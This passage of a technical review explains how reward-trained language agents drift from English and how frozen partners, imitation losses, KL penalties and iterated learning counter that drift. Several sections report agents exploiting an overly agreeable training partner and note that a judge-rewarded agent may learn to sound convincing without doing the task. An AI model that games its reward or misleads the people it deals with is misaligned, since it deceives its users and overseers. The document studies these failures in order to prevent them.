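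It is reasonable to compute the automatic scores every 2% of the planned run, since none of them needs human participants. In the translation game, Lu and colleagues found that a method that had kept English BLEU high collapsed suddenly and reproducibly after 150,000 training steps. An evaluation at 100,000 steps would have shown no sign of this. It also matters which saved version is kept. Lee and colleagues stopped training based on the best German BLEU. That is reasonable for a study of drift, but in ordinary use it can select a version whose English has already decayed.

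Developers should test the agent with people before reward training and again on any version intended for use, with new participants each time. The patterns below apply when the task score is steady or rising. A badly drifted run will usually match several of them.

| Pattern in the log | Likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| NLL and repetition rise, content score holds | Structural drift | Missing function words, runs of one word |
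| NLL holds, content score falls | Semantic drift | Words that keep appearing in place of the expected one |
| NLL and content score hold, but the training partner improves while the frozen receiver or people do worse | Pragmatic drift | Messages that fit several situations but that only the training partner reads correctly |
| NLL rises, but the frozen receiver and people do as well or better | New content in ordinary language | Human messages with the same purpose |
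| Messages look normal, but human text becomes much less probable | Narrower range of language | Variety of messages, and performance on unfamiliar situations |

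## Choosing the training partner: frozen, varied or still learning

A sender has a reason to keep using English as long as its partner interprets the messages as English. A frozen partner, which is trained on human data and not updated during reward training, roughly does this. A partner that is still learning can drift away from English along with the sender, although this is harder if the sender has several partners or the partner handles several tasks.

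### The 2017 recipe

After their first agents drifted, Lewis and colleagues settled on this procedure:

1. Train a model by imitation on the human negotiations, then copy it.
2. Freeze one copy for the rest of training.
3. Have the two copies negotiate. Double the model's raw word scores before sampling, so that a word twice as likely as another becomes four times as likely. This makes freak word choices rarer.
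4. Score the deal and apply REINFORCE to the words that the learning copy wrote.
5. After every four of these reward updates, make one imitation update on 16 examples from the human data.

Training ran for 4,086 conversations. At one reward update per conversation, that means about 1,020 imitation updates using 16,000 human examples, more than the whole training set, which held at most about 10,600. The imitation updates also used a larger step size (0.5, against 0.1 for the reward updates), so the human data probably influenced the finished agent considerably.

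The published agent therefore had two safeguards against drift, the frozen partner and the imitation updates, which probably protect against different failures. If the agent started writing "hat" for the ball, the frozen partner would misinterpret it, leading to a worse deal. But the frozen partner might still respond correctly to "i want hat ball", in which case only the imitation updates would preserve the grammar. Lewis and colleagues did not report results for either safeguard alone, so we can't tell from their scores how much each contributed or whether one would have been enough.

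### Scores against the model and against people

| | Imitation only | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's and partner's scores, against the frozen model | 5.4 and 5.5 | 7.1 and 4.2 |
| Deals reached with the frozen model | 87.9% | 89.9% |
| Agent's and partner's scores, against people | 4.7 and 5.8 | 4.3 and 5.0 |
| Deals reached with people | 76.5% | 67.3% |
| Agent's score in completed deals with people | 6.2 | 6.4 |

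Reward training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the partner it had practised with but lowered it by 0.4 points against people. The agent scored slightly higher than before in the deals people accepted, but they accepted fewer. If they had kept accepting deals at the earlier rate of 76.5%, it would have averaged about 4.9 points. The agent trailed its human partners by 0.7 points, down from 1.1, but only because their scores fell further than its own.

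The agent had learned to exploit one partner. As the agent demanded more, the frozen model's score dropped from 5.5 to 4.2, yet the model agreed to deals slightly more often. Repeating a demand works well on such a partner, but people often preferred zero points to giving in, which the agent had rarely encountered when training with the frozen model.

In negotiations with people, Lewis and colleagues' reward-trained agents averaged fewer points per conversation than their imitation-trained agent, although the paper says they outperformed it. The basic reward-trained agent scored 4.3 and the version that also simulated possible continuations scored 4.6, against 4.7 for imitation alone. The only agent to beat imitation, with 5.2, used simulated continuations without reward training. The paper's claim holds for completed deals, where the two reward-trained agents averaged 6.4 and 8.0 points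 against 6.2. It also holds for the margin over the human partner, since the reward-trained agent that simulated continuations outscored people by 4.6 to 4.2. But the players' aim was to collect points, and a failed negotiation is worth none, so the average over all conversations seems the fairest test.

The agent's English changed much less than its bargaining. Its perplexity on human test messages rose by about 7%. Lewis and colleagues also had each model rank the human message among 2,083 candidates, and the reward-trained agent was marginally closer to people (an average rank of 517.6, compared with 521.8). An agent can evidently fit its training partner too closely while keeping most of its English.

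### What an agreeable partner teaches

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, trace the problem to the frozen partner's readiness to agree. Most of the human negotiations it learns to imitate end in a deal, so it learns to accept almost any terms. In one conversation, the only hat was worth 7 points to the frozen model, each of the three balls was worth 1, and the two books were worth nothing. It accepted the two books and scored zero, while the reward-trained agent took everything else and scored 8.

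An agent trained against such a partner never has to concede. When Chawla and colleagues had two copies of the standard agent negotiate, each kept restating what it wanted. They averaged 1.07 points overall and 6.23 in completed deals, which implies that only about one conversation in six ended in a deal.

The researchers tried changing the reward and the frozen partner. The new "fair" reward was the agent's own score minus 0.75 times the gap between the two players' scores, so an 8–0 split was worth only 2 to the winner, while a 6–6 split was worth 6. The new partner was an agent already trained with rewards, either for its own points or for fairness. They also ended any conversation that reached 20 messages and gave both players zero, so that the agent would earn nothing from a stalemate with a stubborn partner.

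They trained six agents this way and tested each in about 100 negotiations with people.

| Reward | Frozen training partner | Agent's points | Person's points | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own points | Imitation model | 5.58 | 4.70 | 19.8% |
| Own points | Fair agent | 5.20 | 4.59 | 24.4% |
| Own points | Selfish agent | 5.90 | 6.18 | 9.7% |
| Fair | Imitation model | 5.99 | 5.72 | 5.2% |
| Fair | Fair agent | 6.04 | 5.87 | 6.0% |
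| Fair | Selfish agent | 5.80 | 5.59 | 5.2% |

Practice with a selfish partner halved the share of failed negotiations among agents rewarded for their own points. These agents had learned to give way when the alternative was scoring zero. Most of the benefit went to the people they negotiated with, whose average score rose by about 1.5 points. The agents' own scores did not differ significantly across the six versions. Chawla and colleagues favour the selfish agent trained with a selfish partner, but a developer who cares only about the agent's points has little reason to prefer it to a fair agent based on these figures.

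These scores are not directly comparable with those from 2017. In nearly 30% of the conversations, the person and the model recorded different deals, mostly because one of them had made an error, and the researchers corrected the records by hand. Under the 2017 rules, a mismatch scores zero. This may partly explain why the standard agent averaged 5.58 here and 4.3 in the original study.

Chawla and colleagues studied bargaining and did not measure language drift, but their method risks causing it because the selfish partner was itself trained with rewards. If that training changed how the partner interprets some words, the next agent would learn to use them in the changed sense. They also tried to train one agent with various partners, but report that training became unstable when the partner model was not fixed.

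### Several partners that keep learning

Training with several learning partners did work in the image-guessing game. *Community Regularization of Visually-Grounded Dialog* (Agarwal, Gurumurthy and colleagues, 2018) trained one questioner with three answerers, or one answerer with three questioners. All the agents started from imitation-trained models. For each batch of images, the researchers picked one of the three at random, had it hold ten rounds of dialogue with the shared agent, and updated both by REINFORCE. The reward was the improvement in the questioner's estimate of the hidden image.

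The idea of varying the training partner comes from human communities, where a separate private language for each acquaintance would be inefficient. Suppose the questioner and one answerer begin to use "red" for large objects. In the next batch the questioner may be paired with an answerer that still uses "red" for the colour, and the new usage will lower the reward for both. English is the only code all four agents share at the start. They could still drift away from English together, since all four are learning and a new code that spread to the whole group would earn just as much reward.

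| Training | Rank score of human answers | Question grammar | Answer relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.610 | 2.16 | 2.09 |
| One questioner, one answerer | 0.459 | 3.67 | 3.77 |
| One questioner, three answerers | 0.601 | 2.24 | 2.28 |
| Three questioners, one answerer | 0.590 | 1.91 | 1.84 |

To compute the rank score, the answerer orders 100 candidate answers by probability. The human answer earns 1 for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and the score is the average. The last two columns give each system's average place, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst, when 61 judges compared the systems on 102 images. The single pair's language deteriorated badly on all three measures, while the groups' language stayed close to the imitation model's. Agarwal and colleagues report that the groups lost no performance at the guessing task.

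All three reward-training runs were equally long, so each of the three rotating agents received only about a third of the updates and may have drifted less for that reason. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the shared agent received the full number of updates and kept its language too. When one answerer was shared by three questioners, it was ranked best for relevance. But its partners changed more slowly than a single partner would have, which may have helped.

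As in the 2017 recipe, the agents also imitated people to limit drift. At first they did so for nine of the ten rounds in each dialogue, and the researchers reduced this to none over ten passes through the data. The single pair drifted despite having the same schedule, so the extra partners seem to have made the difference. But the judges only read transcripts and never played the game with the agents, so the study did not test whether people could use the messages. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that populations of learning partners may still converge on opaque conventions that fail with people.

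### Several tasks that share one receiver

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, varied the tasks instead. They first analysed a game in which the sender sees a triangle or a square and writes "push red" or "push blue". The receiver reads the message and pushes a red or blue button. Red is correct for the triangle and blue for the square.

Let s be the probability that the sender writes the correct message, and r the probability that the receiver does what the message literally says. The expected reward is

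J = ½ × s × r + ½ × (1 − s) × (1 − r)

The second term is there because a wrong message that the receiver misreads still leads to the right button. Reward training changes s at a rate of r − ½ and r at a rate of s − ½. Suppose the receiver starts at 0.6, so that it usually understands English, and the sender starts at 0.3. At first, the sender's probability rises at a rate of 0.1, but the receiver's falls at a rate of 0.2. The receiver's probability drops below ½ before the sender's rises above ½, and then both fall to zero. The agents finish with a perfect score but with the two messages swapped. Jacob and colleagues prove that this happens whenever s + r starts below 1.

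They then add a second task, which has its own sender and reverses the correct buttons, and use the same receiver for both. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the two senders write "push red" for a triangle. The receiver's r now changes at a rate of ½ × (s₁ − s₂). If the senders start out identical, their effects on the receiver cancel at first, and it keeps its English reading. Meanwhile, each sender adjusts to that reading. The first learns to write "push red" for triangles and the second "push blue", so s₁ rises above s₂ and the receiver becomes more literal. As long as r starts above one half, the swapped code never takes hold. The proof covers only agents with a single parameter, exactly opposed tasks and identical senders, so it explains how the method can work but does not guarantee that it will in a neural network.

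For a realistic test, Jacob and colleagues used MiniRTS, a strategy game in which one agent (the sender) gives orders such as "attack with dragon" and another (the receiver) controls the units. Both agents first imitated human players and then learned from winning and losing. The researchers created versions of the game with different rules for which units beat which. In multitask training, one receiver played three versions, each with a different sender. The senders chose from 500 common human instructions, so the grammar could not decay, but the receiver could still change what the instructions meant.

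The main test paired the trained receivers with senders they had not trained with. The figures are percentages of games won against scripted opponents.

| Unfamiliar sender | One task, 15,000 games | One task, 45,000 games | Three tasks, 45,000 games in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation model, original rules | 48.4 | 59.2 | 60.7 |
| Trained on rule set D | 74.8 | 85.9 | 88.3 |
| Trained on rule set E | 57.5 | 68.7 | 72.9 |
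| Trained on rule set F | 73.2 | 83.8 | 87.3 |

When the multitask and single-task receivers play the same total number of games, multitask training has an advantage of 1.5 to 4.2 percentage points. The advantage is far larger if each version of the game gets 15,000 games, but the multitask receiver then plays three times as many games as the single-task one. On the original rules, with the sender it had trained with, the multitask receiver won 76.5% of games, compared with 86.9% for a single-task pair that had spent all 45,000 games on those rules.

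Jacob and colleagues also checked word meanings directly by ordering the receiver to build a particular unit and recording what it built. The probabilities of building the wrong unit, summed over unit types, came to 2.98 after single-task training and 1.98 after multitask training. Drift was a third lower but still substantial. The meaning of "swordman" was especially prone to shift towards the spearman, a slightly stronger unit. They suggest that receivers that accidentally misread the order won more often, so training reinforced the mistake.

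### Choosing a partner and noticing exploitation

A frozen copy of the imitation model is the sensible default. It needs memory but no training, so it uses less compute than a second learning agent, but a frozen receiver cannot improve. Where one agent only writes and the other only reads, developers can freeze the sender and train the receiver, which rules out drift in the messages. In the translation game, German BLEU was only about two points lower with this setup. It is not an option in bargaining, where each agent both reads and writes.

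If the players' interests conflict, the developer should add a frozen partner that refuses bad deals, after checking that the partner's own English is good. Training a population of learners makes sense when both sides have to improve, but it takes more memory and, for a fixed number of conversations, gives each rotating partner less practice. Combining several tasks is worthwhile only if they require the same words in different situations. When Jacob and colleagues kept budgets equal, combining tasks reduced drift only modestly, and the loss on the main task could be larger than that improvement.

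Developers of agents based on large language models often use a simulated user as the partner, but a more capable model is not necessarily a better partner. In *MIMESIS* (2026), agents trained with a frozen simulator built from human conversations outperformed agents trained with GPT-5.5 when tested with each of nine held-out user models. Because the test users were also models, the result does not establish that the agents would do better with people. An agent can exploit the scoring as well as the partner. In *LOGIGEN*, Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn that an agent rewarded by a model that judges its conversations may learn to sound convincing without completing the task. They instead reward the agent for leaving a database in the correct final state.

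Several signs suggest that an agent is exploiting its partner:

- The score with the training partner rises while the score with an unfamiliar partner stalls or falls.
- The training partner keeps agreeing although its own score is falling.
- The agent repeats a demand in new words, and the partner eventually gives in without getting anything in return.
- Two copies of the trained agent cannot reach a deal with each other. This test needs no human participants. Chawla and colleagues ran 388 conversations for each pairing of their agents, and the standard agent's average ranged from 1.07 to 8.67 points depending on the partner, while the selfish agent with a selfish training partner stayed between 5.49 and 6.85.

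None of these checks replaces a test with people, which can be fairly cheap for a short task. Chawla and colleagues paid $2 per ten-minute session plus fifteen $10 prizes, or about $1,300 for 583 negotiations before any platform fees. They started on Amazon Mechanical Turk but moved to another platform, Prolific, because the data was so poor.

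## Adding an imitation loss or a penalty for leaving the original model

Training with a frozen partner rewards a sender for messages the partner can act on, even if they aren't good English. To preserve the English, developers add a second term to the training objective. This can be an imitation loss, which keeps training the agent on human text while it learns from reward, or a penalty for words that the original model would have been unlikely to write.

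### Supervised self-play

Lowe, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *On the interaction between supervision and self-play in emergent communication*, introduced the term supervised self-play (S2P) for methods that combine reward updates from self-play with imitation updates on human data. The 2017 negotiation recipe is one example, since it alternates between the two. In the version that Lu and colleagues tested in the translation game, every update uses both:

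total loss = interaction loss + α × imitation loss on human data

The interaction loss falls as the agents get better at the task, and the imitation loss falls as they give higher probability to what people wrote. The total loss is the interaction loss plus α times the imitation loss. Suppose a change in the agent would lower the interaction loss by 0.2 and raise the imitation loss by 0.3. The total would rise by 0.1 at α = 1, so training would discourage the change, but it would fall by 0.05 at α = 0.5, so training would favor it.

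In the translation game, the reward came from image captions, and the human data came from the translated TED talks that both agents had first trained on. Lu and colleagues tried three values of α.

| Training | German BLEU | Gain in German | English BLEU | NLL of the messages | Correct image retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 15.7 | – | 29.4 | 2.49 | 21.9% |
| Reward only | 27.1 | 11.4 | 14.5 | 5.33 | 9.7% |
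| α = 0.1 | 27.4 | 11.8 | 19.2 | 4.05 | 13.6% |
| α = 1 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 29.7 | 2.59 | 23.7% |
| α = 5 | 24.6 | 9.0 | 30.8 | 2.51 | 23.5% |

At a weight of 0.1 the English still drifted badly, but at 1 and 5 it held. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1 recovered more than ten points of English BLEU and lowered German by less than 0.1 points, well within the variation between runs. Raising it from 1 to 5 added one more point of English and lowered German by 2.7. The trade-off Lu and colleagues describe between the task and the language therefore appears only at the top of the range. Even at 5, the agents did better on German than when Lu and colleagues froze the sender and trained only the receiver (22.0).

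These values of α don't carry over to other tasks, because the right weight depends on the size of the two losses. An agent that learns from bargaining scores of 0 to 10 needs its own sweep of α. The imitation loss also adds computation. In later experiments by Lu and colleagues, 200,000 training steps took 24 hours with S2P and 17 hours with reward alone.

### The late collapse

The scores in the table come from the point in each run where German BLEU was highest, so they would not show a later failure. Lu and colleagues did find such a failure in their later experiments, where S2P's English BLEU collapsed after about 150,000 steps.

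To look for the cause, they compared the gradients of the two losses for the sender. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the parameters changes a loss fastest. The cosine between two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they point opposite ways. Early in training it stayed near zero, so a step that reduced one loss had little effect on the other. It began to turn negative around the time the English collapsed.

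A negative cosine doesn't by itself mean that the imitation loss will rise, because the combined update still includes a push to reduce it. For a small step, the imitation loss rises only if

cosine < −α × (length of imitation gradient ÷ length of interaction gradient)

With α = 0.5 and gradients of equal length, the cosine has to fall below −0.5. If the interaction gradient is four times as long, it only has to fall below −0.125. A larger α lowers the threshold, which is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that raising α delayed the collapse and reduced the task score. They write in the main text that a larger α "only delays" the collapse, but say in an appendix caption that it might remove it.

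Lu and colleagues suspect that the cause is a mismatch between the human data and the task. TED talks and image captions use different words at different rates, so improving the captions may eventually require changes that make the sender worse at translating talks. The evidence for this is the timing of the two events, and they say that the exact mechanism is unclear. Repeating the run with human translations of captions as the imitation data would test the idea. If the mismatch is the cause, the collapse should disappear. Seeded iterated learning, the next section's subject, avoids the conflict by applying reward and imitation in separate phases.

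Imitation may also work poorly when there is too little human data. In the Lewis game with 25 words, Lu and colleagues had only ten labelled objects for imitation, and the S2P sender's accuracy in the original code became unstable towards the end of training. They think the sender had overfitted the ten examples.

### Whether to imitate first

Some researchers have proposed the opposite order, in which agents first invent a language through self-play and then learn from human examples to map it onto English. Lowe and colleagues compared the two orders in two games, where the goal was to train a listener that could understand an expert speaker of the target language.

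In the first game, the speaker describes an object with six properties, each with ten possible values. It sends six words from a vocabulary of 60, and the target language has one word for each value. Lowe and colleagues counted how many examples of that language the agents needed before the listener reached 95% accuracy on new objects. The second game uses English captions, restricted to a vocabulary of 100 words, and the listener must pick the described image out of ten. For this game, the researchers fixed the total at 10,000 examples and measured accuracy.

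In both games, agents did best when they imitated all the available examples before self-play began. In the object game, though, self-play improved on imitation alone only if the agents had first seen at least 17 examples. For comparison, Lowe and colleagues calculate that a person who could choose the examples would need 14 to work out the whole language.

A smaller experiment, with one property and ten values, shows why the order matters. The examples covered only some of the words. Agents that imitated first learned those words, then matched the remaining words to the remaining values during self-play. Using two words for one value would have left another value without a word and lowered their reward. Agents that began with self-play invented a complete code. Imitation then corrected the words in the examples but left the rest unchanged, so different words now stood for the same value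 and the code no longer solved the task.

The handicap persisted even when the invented languages had exactly the same structure as the target. Lowe and colleagues wrote 50 such languages, which differed only in word meanings and word order. A listener that learned from all 50 before it saw the target language still needed about three times as many examples as one trained with imitation first.

Imitation only at the start is not enough, because self-play can undo what the agents have learned. In the image game, one block of imitation followed by uninterrupted self-play did much worse than alternating between the two. With alternation, accuracy on the target language usually fell after each block of self-play and recovered during the next block of imitation, but it rose overall. Saved versions of such a run are therefore best compared at the same point in the cycle. Freezing the speaker helped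 slightly, but the alternating schedules differed little, and Lowe and colleagues doubt that their ranking would hold elsewhere. *Self-play for Data Efficient Language Acquisition* (2020) reaches similar conclusions about the value of imitation, but its agents did well without any special schedule.

Lowe and colleagues scored the listener, so their results show how to learn to understand a language from few examples, but are less direct evidence about drift in what agents write. Their agents also had no earlier training on large collections of text, so they started with far less English than today's language models.

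### Fresh human examples

An imitation loss also preserves the faults in its data. Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues (2021) studied this in the item-division game in *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents*. Their agents exchanged coded moves, such as "agree" or "propose" with a number of books, hats and balls, so the study concerns bargaining strategy and does not measure language drift.

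Kwon and colleagues deliberately started from a poor dataset, a selection of human negotiations with little variety and many quick agreements. Agents that only imitated it were too willing to compromise. Reward training against a frozen partner made agents repeatedly press it with unfair proposals, as in the other bargaining studies. Mixing in imitation updates stopped this, but made the agents too willing to compromise again.

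Their alternative was to collect new examples where the agent had moved furthest from the old ones:

1. Let the agent negotiate with its partner and learn from reward.
2. Find the agent's least likely move in each negotiation, according to the partner's model.
3. Take the 500 negotiations with the least likely moves, and have an expert take over the partner's side from there.
4. Add the results to the human data, retrain the partner on all of it, and resume reward training.

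The resulting agents did better against their partners than the mixed agents did. Their deals were also Pareto optimal more often than those of the agents trained on reward alone, meaning that no other deal could raise one player's score without lowering the other's. Both results held in simulation and in negotiations with 101 people.

However, the "expert" was a model trained on the full set of human negotiations. Only this method had even indirect access to that better data, so part of its advantage may have come from the data rather than from how it chose examples. When Kwon and colleagues started from more varied data, choosing negotiations at random worked better than choosing the most unusual ones.

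Collecting 500 real human answers for a task this small would cost roughly $80. Kwon and colleagues estimate that each answer takes less than a minute, so the work would take about eight hours at the $9.50 an hour they paid their participants. For a dialogue agent that writes English, a developer could ask people to write the message they would have sent in each unusual situation. That would keep the imitation data close to the agent's current conversations. The TED talks seem to have worked poorly for the translation agents because they lacked this similarity. Nobody has yet shown that collecting such messages prevents drift.

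### The KL penalty

The other anchor needs no further human text, only a frozen copy of the model as it was before reward training. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual objective, which is to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

reward − β × KL(new model ‖ original model)

The new model stands first in the brackets because the average runs over text that it writes. Training programs usually estimate the divergence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

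penalty for a token = β × (log p_new − log p_original)

Suppose the original model gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the new model gives it 0.5. The ratio is 500, and its natural logarithm is 6.2. With β at 0.05, the penalty is 0.31 each time the agent writes the token, so drift is worthwhile whenever the token adds more than about 0.31 to the reward. The exact threshold is slightly higher, at 0.35, because the alternatives are now less probable than they were in the original model and so receive a small bonus.

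Whether the penalty deters drift depends on the scale of the reward. In the bargaining game, a strange token that reliably won one extra ball worth 1 point would gain three times as much as the penalty took away. The best agent under this objective is the original model with the probability of each message multiplied by exp(reward ÷ β) and then rescaled. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as tilting the original model towards high-reward responses. At β = 0.05, one extra point of reward tilts the odds between two messages by a factor of nearly 500 million, while at β = 1 the factor is 2.7. Developers who copy a value of β from another project without checking that project's reward scale may end up with almost no penalty.

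The penalty also depends on how surprising a word is, which is a poor guide to how much it misleads. Suppose an agent wants the ball, and at one point in its message the original model gives "ball" a probability of 0.6 and "hat" 0.1. If the agent now writes "hat" there 60% of the time, the penalty is 0.05 × log 6, or 0.09. That is less than a third of the penalty for the strange token, although a person would notice the strange token and be misled by "hat". If the reference is a general language model that is not given the agent's goal, "hat" and "ball" may be equally likely, and swapping them adds almost no penalty.

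### What each anchor protects

Lu and colleagues point out that the imitation loss and the penalty are related. Minimizing the imitation loss is equivalent to minimizing KL(human data ‖ agent), while the penalty uses KL(agent ‖ original model). Reversing the order of the distributions changes which failures are penalized most heavily.

An imitation loss is better than a KL penalty at keeping the agent's range of language from shrinking. Suppose people phrase an offer in ten equally common ways, and the agent comes to use only one of them. The KL divergence for the whole message is then log 10, or 2.3, so the penalty is only 0.12 at β = 0.05, whereas the imitation loss keeps growing as the other nine phrasings approach zero probability. The KL penalty is better at preventing text that nobody would have written. If the agent writes normal offers 90% of the time and gibberish the rest, every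 human phrasing keeps 90% of its probability, so the imitation loss rises by only about 0.1 per message. The KL penalty applies to each piece of gibberish, and would be about 2.5 for eight tokens as unlikely as the one in the example above.

The imitation loss applies only to situations in the human data, while the KL penalty applies to whatever conversations the agent is having. But the original model computes each word's probability from the words before it, including those that have drifted. After several repetitions of "to me", it may well predict another, in which case the penalty for repeating it would be small.

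There are few direct comparisons. When Lu and colleagues tried a KL penalty in the translation game, with β at 0.1, both the German and the English were worse than with reward alone, and other values were no better. They attribute this to the part of the divergence that rewards randomness in the agent's choice of words. Without that part, the penalty improved on reward alone, though the English still drifted more than under seeded iterated learning. But their reference was a language model trained on captions, without access to the French sentence, so the experiment provides little evidence about the usual penalty, which compares the sender with an earlier version of itself.

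*RSPO* (2025) compares the two directions of the KL penalty in a different kind of self-play, where a language model learns to write answers that a judge prefers to the model's own. Without a penalty, a 7-billion-parameter model began to deteriorate in the third round. KL(new ‖ original) reduced the problem. KL(original ‖ new) made answers shorter and, at higher weights, less often preferred.

### When developers keep the penalty

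Since 2025, developers have disagreed about whether to use a KL penalty for reasoning models, which write a chain of thought (text for their own use) before they answer. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a training system for such models, leaves the penalty out. It argues that the model's text will move far from the original during this training anyway, and that a program checks the final answer, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. According to the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), Open-Reasoner-Zero, Dr. GRPO, SRPO and MiMo also omit the penalty, while Light-R1 and Logic-RL keep it and report good results too. The Skywork-OR1 team dropped the penalty after a trial in which it kept the model so close to the original that its mathematics score stopped improving.

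Other researchers found that they needed the penalty. In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), training easily collapsed without it, and a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent this. *APO* (2025) reports that a model for images and text usually reasoned better without the penalty but did consistently worse on general tests, which looks like forgetting. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) partly reconciles these findings. It argues that the case for dropping the penalty applies mostly to models that have had no fine-tuning, whereas NVIDIA started from one that already wrote coherent reasoning and so had more ability to lose.

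NVIDIA also used a weight of 0.0001. At that weight, the penalty for the token in the worked example would be 0.0006, compared with 0.31 before. These systems rescale their rewards, so the comparison is rough, but a penalty this small can steady training while doing little to discourage odd wording. The developers judged their choices mainly by accuracy, which doesn't measure whether people can still read the text. DeepSeek partly addressed readability in its R1 model by adding a separate reward for keeping to one language.

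Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) give more direct evidence on wording in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* They fine-tuned a language model on a task with a penalty for length. The model learned to prefer the shorter of two equivalent constructions, and the preference spread to constructions that were not in the training data. Clark and colleagues call the experiment a proof of concept, but they found a related pattern in published models. In the Olmo family of open models, the overuse of rare word pairs, measured against paraphrases of the same text, grew from the base model to the instruction-tuned model and again to the reasoning model. A developer who drops the KL penalty no longer penalizes such side effects, so the wording needs to be checked separately even when accuracy holds up.

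Some developers keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference model. NVIDIA replaced it with a recent copy of the model in training because the penalty had begun to outweigh the reward and progress had slowed. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does the same at fixed intervals, to keep a model that is learning to write shorter answers from changing too abruptly. A moving reference makes sense for stabilizing training, but it gives much weaker protection against language drift. At β = 0.05, a token whose probability rises from 0.001 to 0.01 incurs a penalty of 0.12 per use. A reset removes that penalty, and the token can then rise to 0.1 for another 0.12. After a second reset, the token is a hundred times more common than it was in the original model and incurs no penalty. Developers who move the reference should also keep the first one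 and log the divergence from it, since the penalty used in training no longer measures the total drift.

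## Seeded iterated learning: alternating reward and imitation

Seeded iterated learning (SIL) uses human examples only to train the starting model, whereas supervised self-play returns to them throughout reward training. After that, the SIL agent alternates between learning from reward and imitating text written by a copy of itself that was recently trained on reward. The imitation is meant to protect the agent's English, even though the copy is itself drifting. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last.

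### Why the regular parts of a language survive

In 2001 the linguist Simon Kirby simulated a chain of learners, each of whom learned a language from the previous learner's examples and then taught the next. The language began as random strings but became increasingly compositional, with parts of an utterance coming to stand for parts of its meaning. Kirby and colleagues later found the same change in chains of people, according to *Compositionality Through Language Transmission, using Artificial Neural Networks* (2021).

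The regular parts survive because each student hears only some of the language, a restriction known as the transmission bottleneck. A language for five colours and five shapes has to name 25 combinations. If every combination has its own unrelated word, a student who hears 12 has to invent the other 13. If each colour and each shape has its own syllable, the student can work out "red square" from "red circle" and "blue square", and five well-chosen examples are enough to pass on the whole language.

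However, a chain can produce a regular language that differs from the one it started with. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a proof by Griffiths and Kalish that chains of ideal learners converge on whatever the learners were inclined to believe before they saw any examples. It also cites experiments in which chains with no need to communicate produced degenerate languages, which are very easy to learn because, at the extreme, they use a single word for everything.

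Lu and colleagues changed the method to deal with both problems. Each generation includes a reward phase, so the agents have to keep communicating, and each student starts from a seed, a model that already knows the language.

### The procedure

The method begins with a sender and a receiver that have been through imitation training. These are the first students.

1. Copy both students to make a teacher sender and a teacher receiver.
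2. Train the two teachers together on the task reward for k₁ steps.
3. Give the teacher sender scenarios from the task and record its messages, taking its most probable word at each position.
4. Train the student sender to imitate those messages for k₂ steps.
5. Freeze the student sender and train the student receiver on the task reward for k₂′ steps, so that it can read the new messages.
6. Discard the teachers and return to step 1.

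The student sender is never trained on reward directly, so it improves at the task only by imitating teachers that are. It starts each round where it ended the previous one. When Lu and colleagues instead restarted it from the original model each round, the task score soon stopped improving.

### One round of the object game

The Lewis game with 25 words shows how a round works. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, which gives 3,125 possible objects. Words 1 to 5 name the values of the first property, words 6 to 10 those of the second, and so on. For an object with the values 2, 5, 1, 3 and 4, the correct message is 2, 10, 11, 18, 24.

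Lu and colleagues taught the agents this code with only ten objects, because agents that saw more objects solved the game in the original code and never drifted. They used 30 other objects in the reward phase and the remaining 3,085 or so for testing. At the start, the agents got about three of the five words in each message right.

Suppose the student writes 17 instead of 18 for value 3 in the object above, and also uses 17, correctly, for value 2 of the same property. The teachers start with the same fault, then learn from reward for 1,000 steps. Because the receiver cannot tell the two values apart, the sender earns more reward if it uses different words for them. It may start using 18 for value 3, which repairs the code, or some other word, which is drift.

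The student then spends 400 steps imitating the teacher's messages, and its receiver spends 400 steps adjusting to them. The student learns any repair the teacher has made to the code, but is less likely to pick up an odd message the teacher has found for just one object. Each value occurs in about six of the 30 objects, so the student sees its usual word more often than the exception.

A consistent swap is more dangerous. If the teacher swaps 17 and 18 for every object, its code is as regular as the original, so the bottleneck does not filter it out. Only the student's existing habits favor the original code, and enough imitation would overwrite them.

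SIL agents identified the test objects more accurately, and used the original words more, than agents trained on reward alone or with supervised self-play. Agents trained by all three methods identified every training object, so the accuracy of their codes differed only on new objects.

### How long each phase should last

Lu and colleagues varied the lengths of the reward and imitation phases. For each imitation length they tried, an intermediate reward length worked best. A reward phase that is too short ends before the teacher has learned much, and one that is too long lets the teacher drift before the student imitates it. The imitation phase also had to be long enough for the student to pick up what the teacher had learned.

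Very long imitation did no harm when the student imitated the teacher's recorded messages, although the researchers had expected it to be harmful also, because the student would start to copy the teacher's quirks. Longer imitation did lower the language score when the student imitated the teacher's full distribution, meaning the probability of every possible word.

This makes sense because recording only the most probable word leaves out drift that is still in progress. In one run, word 21 gradually replaced word 22 as the name for a value. Suppose a teacher partway through such a change gives the correct word a probability of 55% and the wrong one 40%. Its recorded messages contain only the correct word, so imitation lowers the probability of the wrong one. A student that copies the full distribution inherits the 40%, and the next teacher starts from there.

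Once the wrong word has overtaken the correct one, the recorded messages contain only the wrong word, and imitation reinforces the error. This is another reason to keep k₁ small. It also suggests that, at least in this game, recording only the top choice protected the language more than limiting the number of imitation steps did, although Lu and colleagues had introduced that limit as the bottleneck.

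### Results in the translation game

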